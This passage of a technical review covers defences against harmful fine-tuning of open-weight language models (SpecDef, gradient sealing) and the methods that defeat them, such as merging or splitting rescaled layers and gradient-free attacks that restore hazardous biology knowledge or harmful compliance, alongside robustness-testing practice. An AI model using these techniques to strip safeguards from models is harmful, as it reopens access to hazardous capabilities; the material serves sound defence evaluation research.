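The tenfold rescaling that broke RepNoise was a mild use of SpecDef (short for spectral deformation). With much larger multipliers, SpecDef is a defence that makes fine-tuning fail without changing the model's outputs.

Rosati and colleagues settled on curvature as the way to slow an attacker after considering three alternatives. A defender could look for weights trapped in a bad local minimum, but such minima are rare in deep networks and very hard to find. Moving the weights far from any harmful solution is difficult because pretrained weights already lie close to good solutions for most tasks. They also rejected making gradients too noisy to follow, because Athalye and colleagues had shown in 2018 that attackers easily defeat this defense.

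### How curvature limits the learning rate

Consider a loss with two weights and very different curvatures:

$$L(x, y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(10^4 x^2 + y^2\big)$$

The gradient is $(10^4 x,\; y)$, so one step of gradient descent gives

$$x_{t+1} = (1 - 10^4\eta)\,x_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = (1 - \eta)\,y_t.$$

As in the first section, descent diverges when the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the curvature, which for $x$ is $2 \times 10^{-4}$. At $10^{-4}$, $x$ reaches zero in one step, but $y$ keeps 99.99% of its value at each step. Halving $y$ takes

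$$\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.9999} \approx 6{,}930 \text{ steps.}$$

The previous section's experiments limited attacks to 510 steps. If the knowledge an attacker wants lies along $y$, that many steps cover only 5% of the distance to the minimum. If the curvature were 1 in both directions, an attack with a learning rate of 1 would reach the minimum in one step.

Momentum reduces the problem but does not remove it. Even with Nesterov's method, which has the best possible guarantee for convex losses among methods that use only gradients, the number of steps needed grows with the square root of the largest curvature.

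Rescaling the weights does not shatter the gradient. At the point $(1, 1)$ the gradient is $(10{,}000,\; 1)$, and both components are correct. The slopes change at a constant rate, so an attacker can use the gradient at one point to predict it everywhere else. Dividing each slope by its curvature takes the attacker to the minimum in one step. If the learning rate is too high, successive gradients reverse direction, which could look like shattering in a training log, but the reversals are regular and stop when the attacker lowers the rate.

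### Large singular values and a layer that cancels them

A weight matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions. The singular value decomposition $W = U\Sigma V^\top$ separates these amounts, the singular values on the diagonal of $\Sigma$, from the directions in $U$ and $V$. SpecDef multiplies the largest $k$ singular values by a factor $\alpha$, which turns $\Sigma$ into $\tilde\Sigma$. It then inserts a linear layer $C$ directly after the matrix to cancel the change:

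$$\tilde{W} = U\tilde\Sigma V^\top, \qquad C = U\,\Sigma\tilde\Sigma^{-1}U^\top, \qquad C\tilde{W} = W$$

A network with one neuron per layer shows why this raises the curvature. Let $f = c\,b\,a\,x$, with the input and all three weights equal to 1. With $\alpha = 10{,}000$, the weight $b$ becomes 10,000 and SpecDef inserts a weight $d = 0.0001$ after it. The output $c\,d\,b\,a\,x$ is still 1, but its derivative with respect to $d$ is

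$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial d} = c\,b\,a\,x = 10{,}000.$$

For the squared-error loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(f - t)^2$ with target $t$, the curvature in $d$ is the square of this derivative, $10^8$. Plain gradient descent then needs a learning rate below about $2 \times 10^{-8}$.

AdamW handles large gradients by rescaling them, but each step still moves $d$ by roughly the learning rate. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, one step changes both $d$ and the output by a tenth. In a matrix with thousands of inputs, many such changes add up, much as small pixel changes do in FGSM.

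Rosati and colleagues proved that a network's largest curvature is at least the product of a chosen weight matrix's largest singular value and factors that depend on the surrounding layers and how well their directions line up. Those factors can be small, so in most language-model experiments the researchers rescaled 25 singular values in each of five randomly chosen matrices.

The multiplier $\alpha$ is based on the lowest learning rate at which a model still learns. For many language models this rate is about $10^{-6}$, which suggests an $\alpha$ of about $10^6$, though a smaller value was often enough. Rescaling ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, takes under 15 seconds.

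### What happened when they fine-tuned the models

The main test used an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model in which another unlearning method, ELM, had already suppressed knowledge of hazardous biology. The attack was the same as in the previous section, run at five learning rates from $10^{-6}$ to $3 \times 10^{-5}$. A separate test fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 model to answer harmful requests. The table gives results at $10^{-6}$, the rate hardest to defend against. Each entry shows the average number of steps before a run reached 60% or diverged, with the final score in brackets.

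| Multiplier $\alpha$ | Relearning biology | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 120 (61.6%) | 293 (61.9%) |
| 1,000 | 176 (42.4%), at least one run diverged | 33 (67.4%), at least one run diverged |
| 2,500 | 46 (30.5%), all diverged | 20 (65.0%), at least one run diverged |
| 10,000 | 13 (20.4%), all diverged | 13 (61.7%), at least one run diverged |
| 1,000,000 | 10 (21.6%), all diverged | 10 (4.3%), all diverged |

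From a multiplier of 2,500 upwards, every relearning run diverged at all five rates. For harmful requests, every run diverged only at the largest multiplier tested, one million. The middle rows of the harmful-requests column are hard to interpret because the automatic classifier sometimes rates a broken model's gibberish as harmful. Rescaling changed the model's scores on standard benchmarks by at most one point, even with a multiplier of a billion.

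A multiplier that is too small can help the attacker, since it enlarges the gradients without causing divergence. RepNoise is the clearest example. It had resisted harmful fine-tuning at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, but after SpecDef with a multiplier of 1,000, harmful answers reached 70.5% in about 40 steps at the same learning rate, and no run diverged.

Protection also depended on the learning rate in experiments with the image generator Stable Diffusion. The model had lost the ability to imitate Van Gogh, and the attack used LoRA to try to restore it. A multiplier of 10,000 prevented this at a rate of $10^{-4}$, but at $10^{-6}$ the style came back about as fully as in an unprotected model. A multiplier of a billion prevented recovery at every rate tested, down to $10^{-7}$.

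### A broken model counts as a success

Rosati and colleagues count a diverged run as a success for the defence, reasoning that an attacker wants a useful model. In several of the image experiments counted as successes, the attacked model produced only black pictures. This is a fair way to score an attack, and *TamperBench* likewise gives an attacker no credit for a ruined model. But the attacker still has the released weights and can start again with other settings.

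Divergence is also no evidence of what a model knows. The researchers applied SpecDef to an ordinary Llama 3 chat model, which had undergone no unlearning and answered about 51% of the held-out biology questions correctly. With a multiplier of 10,000, this model diverged at every learning rate too. By this measure it resists relearning, even though it can still answer many of the questions.

Since $C\tilde{W} = W$, the rescaled network computes the same function as before, apart from small rounding errors. It can still answer whatever it could answer before, so any forgetting in the main test came from ELM.

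### Optimisers that estimate curvature

SpecDef can make even optimisers that estimate curvature diverge, although dividing each slope by its curvature solved the quadratic in one step. Sophia and AdaHessian had quickly undone several earlier defences, but against SpecDef, Sophia diverged in every run at a multiplier of 1,000, and AdaHessian did so at 10,000. Muon, which evens out the singular values of each update, did better. At a multiplier of 1,000 and a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, it reached 62% in about 140 steps, compared with 316 on the model without SpecDef. At a multiplier of 100,000, all its runs diverged.

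Sophia and AdaHessian estimate only how the slope for each weight changes when that same weight moves. SpecDef puts most of the new curvature into interactions between weights. We can see the difficulty by turning the axes of the quadratic by 45 degrees. Its matrix of second derivatives becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 5000.5 & 4999.5 \\ 4999.5 & 5000.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The diagonal entries are now equal, so an optimiser that uses only the diagonal shortens both steps by the same factor. The steep direction is still 10,000 times as steep as the flat one.

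Newton's method uses the whole matrix and would solve this quadratic in one step. But in a real network, the curvature changes as the weights move, and SpecDef often makes it change faster. Rosati and colleagues tested more thorough methods on a network small enough for the full matrix to be computed, which had to separate two intertwined spirals. They retuned each optimiser after applying SpecDef. KFAC, which estimates curvature in blocks, fell from 84% to 62% accuracy, and Adam from 81% to 65%. Newton's method reached only about 62% both before and after SpecDef, so its result is weak evidence about the defence.

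### How an attacker can undo it

The simplest attack is to find the matrices $\tilde{W}$ and $C$ and multiply them. This recovers $W$ without an optimiser, because there is no activation function between the two. The researchers acknowledge this and did not try to hide the inserted layers.

An attacker could also freeze the pair so that its product stays equal to $W$. In exact arithmetic, the loss would then depend on the remaining weights just as it did before. In one experiment that seems to conflict with this, GPT-OSS-20B diverged under LoRA at all three rates tested when the multiplier was 10,000, even though LoRA freezes the original weights. Perhaps some of the trainable LoRA weights acted on the inserted layers, or rounding errors in the enlarged activations contributed.

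Their limit theorem covers defenders who hide the rescaling better. Suppose the largest singular value in any layer is $M$. An attacker can split such a layer into two matrices with largest singular values $r$ and $M/r$. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at $r = \sqrt{M}$. Splitting the layer into $k$ matrices reduces the maximum to

$$M^{1/k},$$

and doing this to all $n$ layers adds at most $(k-1)n$ linear layers. With $M = 10^6$, two extra layers for each original one bring the maximum down to 100, and five bring it down to 10. The attacker's cost grows only with the logarithm of the defender's multiplier.

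The researchers tested this on a Llama model with one rescaled layer, at a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-5}$. One added layer undid a multiplier of $10^5$, two undid $10^6$ and three undid $10^9$. In each case the attack again reached at least 60% on the biology questions within 130 steps.

Undoing SpecDef takes more memory and time when it covers the whole network. SpecDef roughly doubled the size of SmolLM2, a model with 360 million parameters. The attack then enlarged it about fourfold for a multiplier of $10^5$ and tenfold for $10^7$. With the $10^7$ multiplier, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds, which a single consumer graphics card can still handle.

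A further theorem extends the limit to defences other than SpecDef. If the training data are bounded and the activation functions do not amplify their inputs much, only the weight matrices can raise the curvature without limit. Any defence that relies on raising it this way while preserving the model's outputs is therefore open to the same attack. The researchers conclude that slowing convergence cannot protect against a capable attacker. They suggest that future work might add gradient obfuscation to make the attack harder to carry out, although they had rejected noisy gradients as a defence on their own.

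### Gradient sealing

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, take nearly the opposite approach and make selected gradients small. They also go beyond unlearning by trying to stop a model from acquiring knowledge it may never have had.

The method uses the activation function SiLU, which Llama and Qwen models use in their feedforward blocks. For an input $u$, SiLU outputs $u\,\sigma(u)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The slope of SiLU is 0.5 at $u = 0$, about −0.05 at −4 and −0.001 at −9. The gradient for a gate's weights contains this slope as a factor, so little of the training signal passes through a gate whose input is very negative.

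To choose the gates, the developer briefly trains a disposable copy of the model on forbidden text and records which gate inputs rise. Training then restarts from the original weights, with a penalty on the chosen gates $\mathcal{G}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{seal}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_f,\; g \sim \mathcal{G}}\Big[\max\big(0,\; u_g(x) - \tau\big)^2\Big]$$

The threshold $\tau$ is negative, for example −4. The full loss also includes the usual forget and retain terms.

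Li and colleagues tested the method on Zephyr-7B with 150 steps of fine-tuning on hazardous biology texts. After 125 steps, the sealed model scored 34.13% on WMDP-Bio, compared with 34.83% for RMU, the best competing method, and 65.36% for the undefended model. If the test used all 1,273 questions, the sampling error of each score is about 1.3 points, so the 0.7-point lead over RMU could easily be due to chance. RMU had a slightly better average score over the first 75 steps.

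The attack on Zephyr used a single learning rate, $4 \times 10^{-6}$, and each result comes from one run. The choice of learning rate can change the result. In the previous section's experiments, RMU held at $10^{-6}$ and failed at $5 \times 10^{-6}$, though against a different attack on a different model. A higher rate or a different optimiser might also overcome the small gradients.

The method did not work on every model. In one test, the attacker taught models new facts about invented authors, different from the facts the developer had used for sealing. After five passes through the data, Qwen3.5-9B scored 92.85% for reproducing the answers when sealed and 90.92% when undefended.

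Measurements inside the smaller Qwen3.5-2B suggest that the seal is partial and that an attack weakens it. The average size of the slope at the chosen gates fell from 0.40 to 0.31 after sealing, then rose to 0.37 during the attack. Only about 3% of the gate inputs were below the threshold at first, and 0.6% were afterwards. Sealing still had some effect, since the model was somewhat easier to attack without the penalty, with a score of 5.8% after ten passes compared with 5.4% with the penalty.

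Sealing intentionally causes mild gradient masking by shrinking gradients, whereas SpecDef leaves them large and makes the steps unstable. Neither method makes gradients erratic.

### Protection against accidents

Rosati and colleagues argue that SpecDef is useful when there is no determined attacker. Fine-tuning can remove a model's safety training by accident, and the user may not notice until the model answers a request it should have refused. With SpecDef, a careless training run produces an obviously broken model instead. Anyone who wants to train the model has to merge the layers first, which is easy but has to be done deliberately. The researchers suggest that this could help developers act responsibly and limit their liability. It might also stop a model from learning unsafe behaviour that its training happens to reward.

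SpecDef also blocks harmless training. *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, an earlier workshop paper by Rosati, Dionicio and others from the same team, presented a global lock on training for any task as the goal. But many users choose open-weight models mainly because they can fine-tune them. The team hopes that later versions will raise the curvature only for particular kinds of data.

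Gradient sealing is more selective. After two passes through economics texts, three sealed models had losses within 0.005 of the undefended models'. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) describes BECON, another defence aimed specifically at harmful fine-tuning. BECON slows such training but doesn't prevent it, and harmful answers increased when the attacker raised the learning rate to $5 \times 10^{-5}$ or trained for 20 epochs. This delay may protect a user who trains briefly with default settings, but an attacker can train for longer.

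## Tests that separate masked gradients from real robustness

With SpecDef, fine-tuning failed even on a model that could still answer the questions. Attacks on images can also fail without showing that the model is robust, and in 2018 Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of this. All five rest on the reasoning that an attacker with all of another attacker's options, and more, should do at least as well. If the attacker with more options does worse, their attack has missed a way to succeed.

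### Five warning signs

A one-step attack should not beat an iterative one, because the iterative attacker could take the same step and stop. When the one-step attack does win, the iterative attack has probably got stuck at a local maximum of the loss, but there are other possible causes. For example, FGSM, a one-step attack, beat an iterative attack on a random-resizing defense because the iterative attack had fitted its changes to 21 fixed patterns. A win for the iterative attack is only weak evidence that the gradients are reliable. After catastrophic overfitting, iterative attacks do far better than one-step attacks, yet the network's gradients still give FGSM a poor direction.

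Black-box attacks, which use at most the model's outputs, should not beat white-box attacks, because a white-box attacker has the gradients and could also run the same black-box attack. A black-box attack that does better suggests that the gradients are masked. For example, if a defence rounds a network's final scores very finely, backpropagation gives a slope of zero, but an attacker can still measure the slope by comparing the outputs for two different images. Before anyone broke thermometer encoding, images made on a different network reduced its accuracy to 67%, while its designers' white-box attack left it at 80%.

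However, a small lead for the black-box attack does not always mean that gradients are masked. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a black-box attack ahead on eight of nine MNIST networks, by 0.6 to 5.6 percentage points. One of these networks has a proof that at least 93.32% of the test images have no adversarial example within the perturbation limit. The best gradient attack reduced its accuracy to 94.88%, so it missed adversarial examples for at most 1.6% of the images.

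If there is no limit on the change, every attack should succeed, because the attacker can replace the image with a picture of something else. Changing each pixel by up to half the brightness range is already enough to turn every image the same plain grey. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on machine learning for paper ballots, reports an iterative attack that left 16% accuracy even though it could change every pixel to any value. In another case, the iterative attacks also failed to reduce accuracy to 0%, but FGSM, which takes only one step, succeeded, which is a second warning sign. Success without a limit is only weak evidence against masking, since gradients that are useful over long distances can still be useless within the short distance that a defence is meant to cover.

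Random search should not find adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss, because it is a very weak attack. In the linear unit from the first section, FGSM changes the total by $\varepsilon m n$. With random signs, most of the changes cancel, and the total typically changes by about $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, that is about 55 times smaller. If random search still finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss, the gradients are probably of very little use for finding them.

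Randomized classifiers are an exception. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tried a few thousand random changes per image on one such defence, and its accuracy on MNIST fell below 50%. They then noticed that the classifier misclassified unaltered images 5–10% of the time, so an attacker could have submitted the same image repeatedly until it made a mistake.

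Finally, a larger limit on the change should raise the success rate, because every change that was allowed before is still allowed. If success does not rise, the attack isn't using the higher limit, but the reason may be trivial. For example, ten PGD steps of one brightness level each cannot move a pixel by more than ten levels, so raising the limit from 10 to 20 makes no difference, however good the gradients are.

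### Checklists and adaptive attacks

Athalye and colleagues warned that their signs might not cover every case of masking. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, expanded them into a long checklist, much of which tests the attack instead of the defence:

- Double the number of steps. If success rises, the attack had not finished.
- Fix the random choices of a randomised defence. If the attack still fails, it probably contains an error.
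- Remove the parts meant to provide security. The attack should succeed on what is left.
- Try any new attack on a model that is known to be weak.
- Count an image as robust only if every attack fails on it.

The last item matters because different attacks can succeed on different images. If one attack succeeds on half the images and a second succeeds on the other half, the model's accuracy is 50% under each attack, even though every image is vulnerable to one of them.

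Carlini and his co-authors called their list "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless defence could pass every item, and PGD training, one of the strongest defences known, did not pass them all. They put more weight on adaptive attacks, in which the attacker first asks why a particular defence might stop the usual attacks.

By 2020, nearly all new defence papers included an adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen of these defences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own defence. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and the researchers concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

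One of the thirteen defenses, k-winners-take-all (k-WTA), is designed to make gradients useless. In each layer it keeps the $k$ largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are largest, which makes the loss jump. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss over changes of at most 0.1% and found it roughly flat between sudden jumps. The gradient is correct on each plateau but carries no information about the next one. This is gradient shattering in the 2017 sense. During 400 steps of PGD, the loss fluctuated wildly and the attack found adversarial examples seemingly by chance.

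They got past this by measuring the slope over a much wider area, using 20,000 random changes $\delta_j$ at each step. A standard estimate of this kind is

$$g(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2 M}\sum_{j=1}^{M/2}\big[L(x+\delta_j) - L(x-\delta_j)\big]\,\delta_j,$$

where $M$ is the number of samples and $\sigma$ their typical size, here eight brightness levels. It compares losses on different plateaus, so it includes the jumps. (The formula in their paper averages backpropagated gradients instead, which would miss the jumps, but their text describes the method as finite differences.) The attack reduced an ordinary k-WTA network from a claimed 13.1% to 0%, and an adversarially trained one from 50.0% to 0.16%. Adversarial training alone does much better than that, so k-WTA had made it worse.

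### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein wanted a minimum test that needs no tuning. They blamed many failures of PGD on its fixed step size and on the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classifiers.

Their replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with steps twice as long as the limit on the change. At set checkpoints, if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step length and continues from the best point so far.

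The problem with cross-entropy appears when a network is extremely confident. If $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$ and $p_i$ its probability, the gradient for an image of class $y$ is

$$\nabla_x \text{CE} = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\big(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\big).$$

Suppose the logits are 200 for the correct class and 0 and −100 for the others. The second class has a probability of about $10^{-87}$, which a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds to zero, and the whole gradient vanishes. Dividing the logits by ten changes none of the network's decisions, but that probability becomes $2 \times 10^{-9}$ and the gradient has a direction again. Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio (DLR) avoids this dependence on scale:

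$$\text{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. In the example, the loss is $-200/300 = -0.67$ both before and after the division. One CIFAR-10 network had 79.7% accuracy under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss and 41.2% with a version of the DLR loss.

AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD with each loss, along with FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest input change that alters the model's decision, and Square Attack, a random search that uses only the model's outputs. For all but one of 49 published models without randomness, AutoAttack measured lower accuracy than the original paper reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight of those.

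AutoAttack is still only a minimum test. An adversarially trained k-WTA network kept 18.5% accuracy under AutoAttack but almost none under the tailored attack. Of AutoAttack's four attacks, Square Attack was the most effective, and FAB did not fool the network on any additional images.

Masking can also defeat AutoAttack much more thoroughly. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) put a small denoising network in front of a frozen classifier and trained only the denoiser, on adversarial images, for at most one pass through the data at a learning rate of around $10^{-6}$. The denoiser has a skip connection and contains no rounding, randomness or long loop. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a single model and for a defence that picks one of three models at random for each query.

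| Attack | One model | Random choice of three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 91% |
| PGD, 50 steps | 88% | 89% |
| Square Attack | 1% | 74% |
| PGD with BPDA around the denoiser | 0% | 3% |

The black-box attack immediately exposed the masking in the single model. Choosing models at random made the masking much harder to detect this way, because Square Attack keeps or rejects each change by comparing outputs, which now came from different models. With adversarially trained classifiers behind the denoisers, a random set of three kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack but 18.2% under an adaptive attack. Models with the denoiser still showed one sign of masking, since their accuracy fell slowly as the allowed perturbation grew and did not reach zero even at the maximum.

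### A re-test with its own mistake

*Ensemble everything everywhere*, a 2024 defence by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, feeds the same network several noisy versions of an image at different resolutions. It combines predictions from several layers using a rule named CrossMax, which rescales the scores and then takes the third-highest for each class, so that wrong scores from one or two layers cannot determine the result.

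The defence seemed to pass the unlimited test. An attack that started from a blank image and aimed for "cat" produced cat-like features, as attacks on truly robust networks do. The defence's designers claimed 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* reports the following results for models trained with the designers' published code.

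| Attack, at most eight brightness levels | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaged over the randomness (EOT) | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

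Each figure comes from 100 images, so differences of a few points mean little. The biggest single improvement to the attack on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax while generating the adversarial images. Those images also fooled the original defence with CrossMax in place, so CrossMax had been hiding weaknesses instead of removing them.

Two quick tests would have revealed the problem. The first was a plot of the loss around an image, which showed large spikes that mostly disappeared when the researchers held the random choices constant. The second was a unit test from *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), which replaces the classifier's last layer with one that guarantees every image has an adversarial example nearby, then runs the attack. This test is unusually informative because the right answer is known in advance. The original attack found an adversarial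 example for only 60% of the images.

Fort found that the first version of the re-test was also faulty. Each stage of the attack measured the limit from the previous stage's output, so the final changes could be ten times too large. The corrected attack still broke the defence, but the re-test team now recommends saving the adversarial images and checking them with a separate program.

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu, 2021) proposes six automatic indicators that a gradient attack has gone wrong, each with a suggested fix. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) criticises the usual tests for giving only a yes-or-no answer, and proposes measures of how strongly a network masks its gradients.

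### The same tests for attacks on weights

Nearly all of these tests have a counterpart for fine-tuning, but the counterparts can mislead in different ways.

| Test on images | Version for weights | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Try several step sizes and starting points | Try several learning rates, schedules, optimisers and random seeds | The best of many runs may be a lucky one |
| One-step attacks should not beat iterative ones | Low-rank fine-tuning should not beat full fine-tuning | The two need different learning rates |
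| Random changes should not succeed | Training on harmless text should not restore the knowledge | The text may contain some of the forgotten material |
| A larger limit should raise success | More steps or data should raise success | A long run can ruin the model unless the attacker keeps an earlier version |
| Black-box attacks should not beat white-box ones | Attacks without gradients should not beat fine-tuning | The two may exploit different weaknesses |
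| Unlimited attacks should succeed | The attack should cost as much as on a model that never saw the data | Such a model is rarely available |

Low-rank methods such as LoRA belong in every evaluation because they can reveal when a full fine-tuning attack is poorly optimized. Full fine-tuning can make any weight change that a low-rank method can, so if the low-rank attack does better, the full attack has failed to find weights it could have reached. Low-rank attacks did better against TAR until Qi and colleagues improved the learning-rate schedule for full fine-tuning.

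Hossain and colleagues ran their attack sweeps on 21 open-weight models with nine kinds of tampering, including attacks on activations as well as weights. Most of the safeguards that developers had added through training failed.

An evaluator can also apply the unit test to unlearning by running the attack on a model that certainly has the knowledge and checking whether the attack recovers it. Fine-tuning failed such a test on the ordinary chat model with SpecDef applied.

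### From unlimited attacks to budgets

The unlimited test has to be modified before it can be applied to unlearning. An attacker with no limit on changes to the weights could replace them with those of another model, or train until the model learns the missing subject. This attack would succeed even if the original model had never known anything about the subject, so its success doesn't show that unlearning failed. It is more useful to measure the resources the attack needs.

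For images, Carlini and colleagues dismissed limits on computation, because few real attackers could afford 100 steps but not 1,000. With a large language model, the difference between 100 steps and 100,000 can be decisive. One way to define the cost is

$$B(\theta) = \min\Big\{\, b \;:\; \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_b} S\big(a(\theta)\big) \geq \tau \Big\},$$

where $\mathcal{A}_b$ is the set of attacks that cost at most $b$, $S$ is the score of the attacked model and $\tau$ is the score that counts as success. The maximum is important. If evaluators try only one learning rate, they measure the cost of a badly tuned attack.

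The effort needed to attack an unlearned model can be compared with the effort needed to attack a reference model trained without the relevant data. If the unlearned model takes much less effort, it probably kept some of the knowledge. If the two take about the same effort, the attacker has gained little from starting with the unlearned model. If the unlearned model takes much more effort, that is also suspicious, because removing all the knowledge should only make it about as hard to attack as the reference. Its weights must be a poor starting point for learning the subject, whether because of masked gradients, badly scaled curvature or something else.

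The *DETER* experiments are an example of the third case, since the attack required about 20 times as many resources against active suppression as against document filtering alone. Some of that difference may come from knowledge that the document filter let through. But the attack also required nine times as many resources as it did against the stricter filter for individual words, and slow learning seems a more likely explanation for that gap than more thorough removal of knowledge.

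The comparison takes a lot of compute. O'Brien and colleagues had to train their filtered models from scratch, which few people who propose safeguards for existing models can do. The reference model must also match the unlearned model in size, architecture and general ability, or the two results will differ for reasons unrelated to unlearning.

### Attacks that need no gradients

Tamirisa and colleagues described TAR as the first method to prove robust "under the rigorous red-teaming evaluation that we consider", which consisted of fine-tuning attacks. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026), Kuo, Smith and Yadav tested TAR and another safeguard, SEAM, against two attacks that compute no gradients. SEAM makes the gradients for harmful and harmless text point in opposing directions, so that harmful fine-tuning damages the whole model.

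The attacks raised the rate of harmful answers from under 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model, the safeguard and the set of requests. One TAR model was an exception, answering 29% of the requests in HarmBench before any attack. The paper also reports both 33% and 77% for what appears to be the same attack on that model, but the general finding does not depend on this result.

On images, a black-box attack that beats a gradient attack is a sign of masking, but here the same pattern appears in an undefended model whose gradients nobody had tried to mask. In a direct comparison on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, fine-tuning the undefended version produced harmful answers to 77% of requests, while a gradient-free attack produced them for 99%. For SEAM, the figures were 73% and 98%, a slightly wider gap.

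The reasoning behind the sign fails because a fine-tuning attacker follows the gradient of only one loss on one set of examples, and there are other ways to attack a model using its weights. For SEAM, the result therefore mostly shows that earlier evaluations missed a way to attack the model. The result for TAR is less clear. Fine-tuning succeeded on 50% of requests and the gradient-free attack on 83%, a gap of 33 points compared with 22 for the undefended model. Masking could explain the extra 11 points, but so could the unstable start that a longer warm-up fixed in the earlier tests.

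A more direct test is possible whenever an attack without gradients produces altered weights $\theta'$ that work. Researchers could compare the actual change in the fine-tuning loss with the change that the gradient predicts:

$$L(\theta') - L(\theta) \quad \text{and} \quad \nabla_\theta L(\theta)\cdot(\theta' - \theta)$$

If the loss falls a long way along this route but the gradient predicts no fall, the gradient does not reveal the route. If the gradient predicts the fall but fine-tuning took a different route, this one was visible in the gradient and the attack did not follow it. Curvature can make the prediction wrong in any model, so the undefended model is needed for comparison. Kuo and colleagues did not make this measurement.

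The distinction matters less when deciding whether to release a model, because the safeguarded models could still give harmful answers, regardless of why an earlier attack failed. Kuo and colleagues recommend testing with both kinds of attack.

### What a certificate adds

A defence may pass every test only because the attacks were too weak to find its flaws. Most of the thirteen defences from 2020 had survived adaptive attacks by their own designers. Passing is stronger evidence when the same attack also passes a unit test, which shows that it can find weaknesses in a similar model. Running many random trials is no substitute for such an attack, because a million trials have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in a billion.

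Certified robustness works differently. Instead of looking for an adversarial example, a certificate calculates a limit on what the network can output anywhere in the allowed neighbourhood. Suppose a pixel $x$ can take any value from 0.4 to 0.6, and the correct class leads its nearest rival by

$$1 - 4\rho(x - 0.5) - 4\rho(0.5 - x).$$

Each rectifier outputs between 0 and 0.1, so the lead is at least $1 - 0.4 - 0.4 = 0.2$ and no allowed change can alter the decision. The calculation does not use gradients, so gradient masking cannot inflate the result.

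It can be too pessimistic, however. The two rectifiers are never on together, so the true minimum is 0.6. If both 4s were 6s, the same calculation would give −0.2 and certify nothing, although the true minimum would be 0.4. The real robust accuracy of a network therefore lies between two measured values:

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\leq\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\leq\; \text{accuracy under attack}$$

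For the certified MNIST network mentioned earlier, these limits are 93.32% and 93.96%, so a better attack could find almost nothing more. Such narrow ranges are unusual. Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that most proof methods worked only for networks designed for them, and that they often certified far less robustness than the best uncertified defences appeared to have. A certificate also covers only one kind of change to the images it was computed for, so it gives no guarantee for a new image or for a rotation.

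None of the language-model safeguards described so far has a proven guarantee against fine-tuning. An attacker can move the weights far from their starting values and, with enough training, teach the model the subject from scratch. A guarantee would have to set a limit on the attacker's resources and hold for every attack within that limit, including attacks that use no gradients.

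## How a sweep selects for masked gradients, and how to prevent it

The tests in the previous section examine a finished model. By then, a developer who ran a sweep has already chosen that model over others, and that choice can favour masked gradients even if nobody intended this.

In this invented example, a developer trains a model to unlearn hazardous biology, using four values of a loss coefficient, then tries to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. The figures are WMDP-Bio scores after the attack. Lower scores are better for the defender, and random guessing scores 25%. The fixed attack uses one of the five learning rates tried in the next column.

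| Coefficient | One fixed attack | Best of five attack learning rates | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 60% | 2 |
| 10 | 45% | 52% | 7 |
| 100 | 31% | 57% | 26 |
| 1,000 | 26% | 61% | 35 |

A coefficient of 1,000 ranks best under the fixed attack, which scores barely above guessing. But it is the worst of the four coefficients against an attacker who can choose the learning rate, and 10 is the best. Raising the coefficient from 1 to 1,000 lowered the fixed attack's score by 32 points, while the best attack recovered slightly more than it did at 1.

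If $S(c, a)$ is the score that attack $a$ reaches on the model trained with coefficient $c$, and $a_0$ is the fixed attack, then

$$S(c, a_0) = \max_a S(c, a) - g(c), \qquad g(c) \geq 0.$$

The gap $g(c)$ corresponds to what Uesato and colleagues called obscurity in image classifiers. A sweep that minimises the left-hand side rewards a one-point increase in the gap as much as a one-point increase in real protection.

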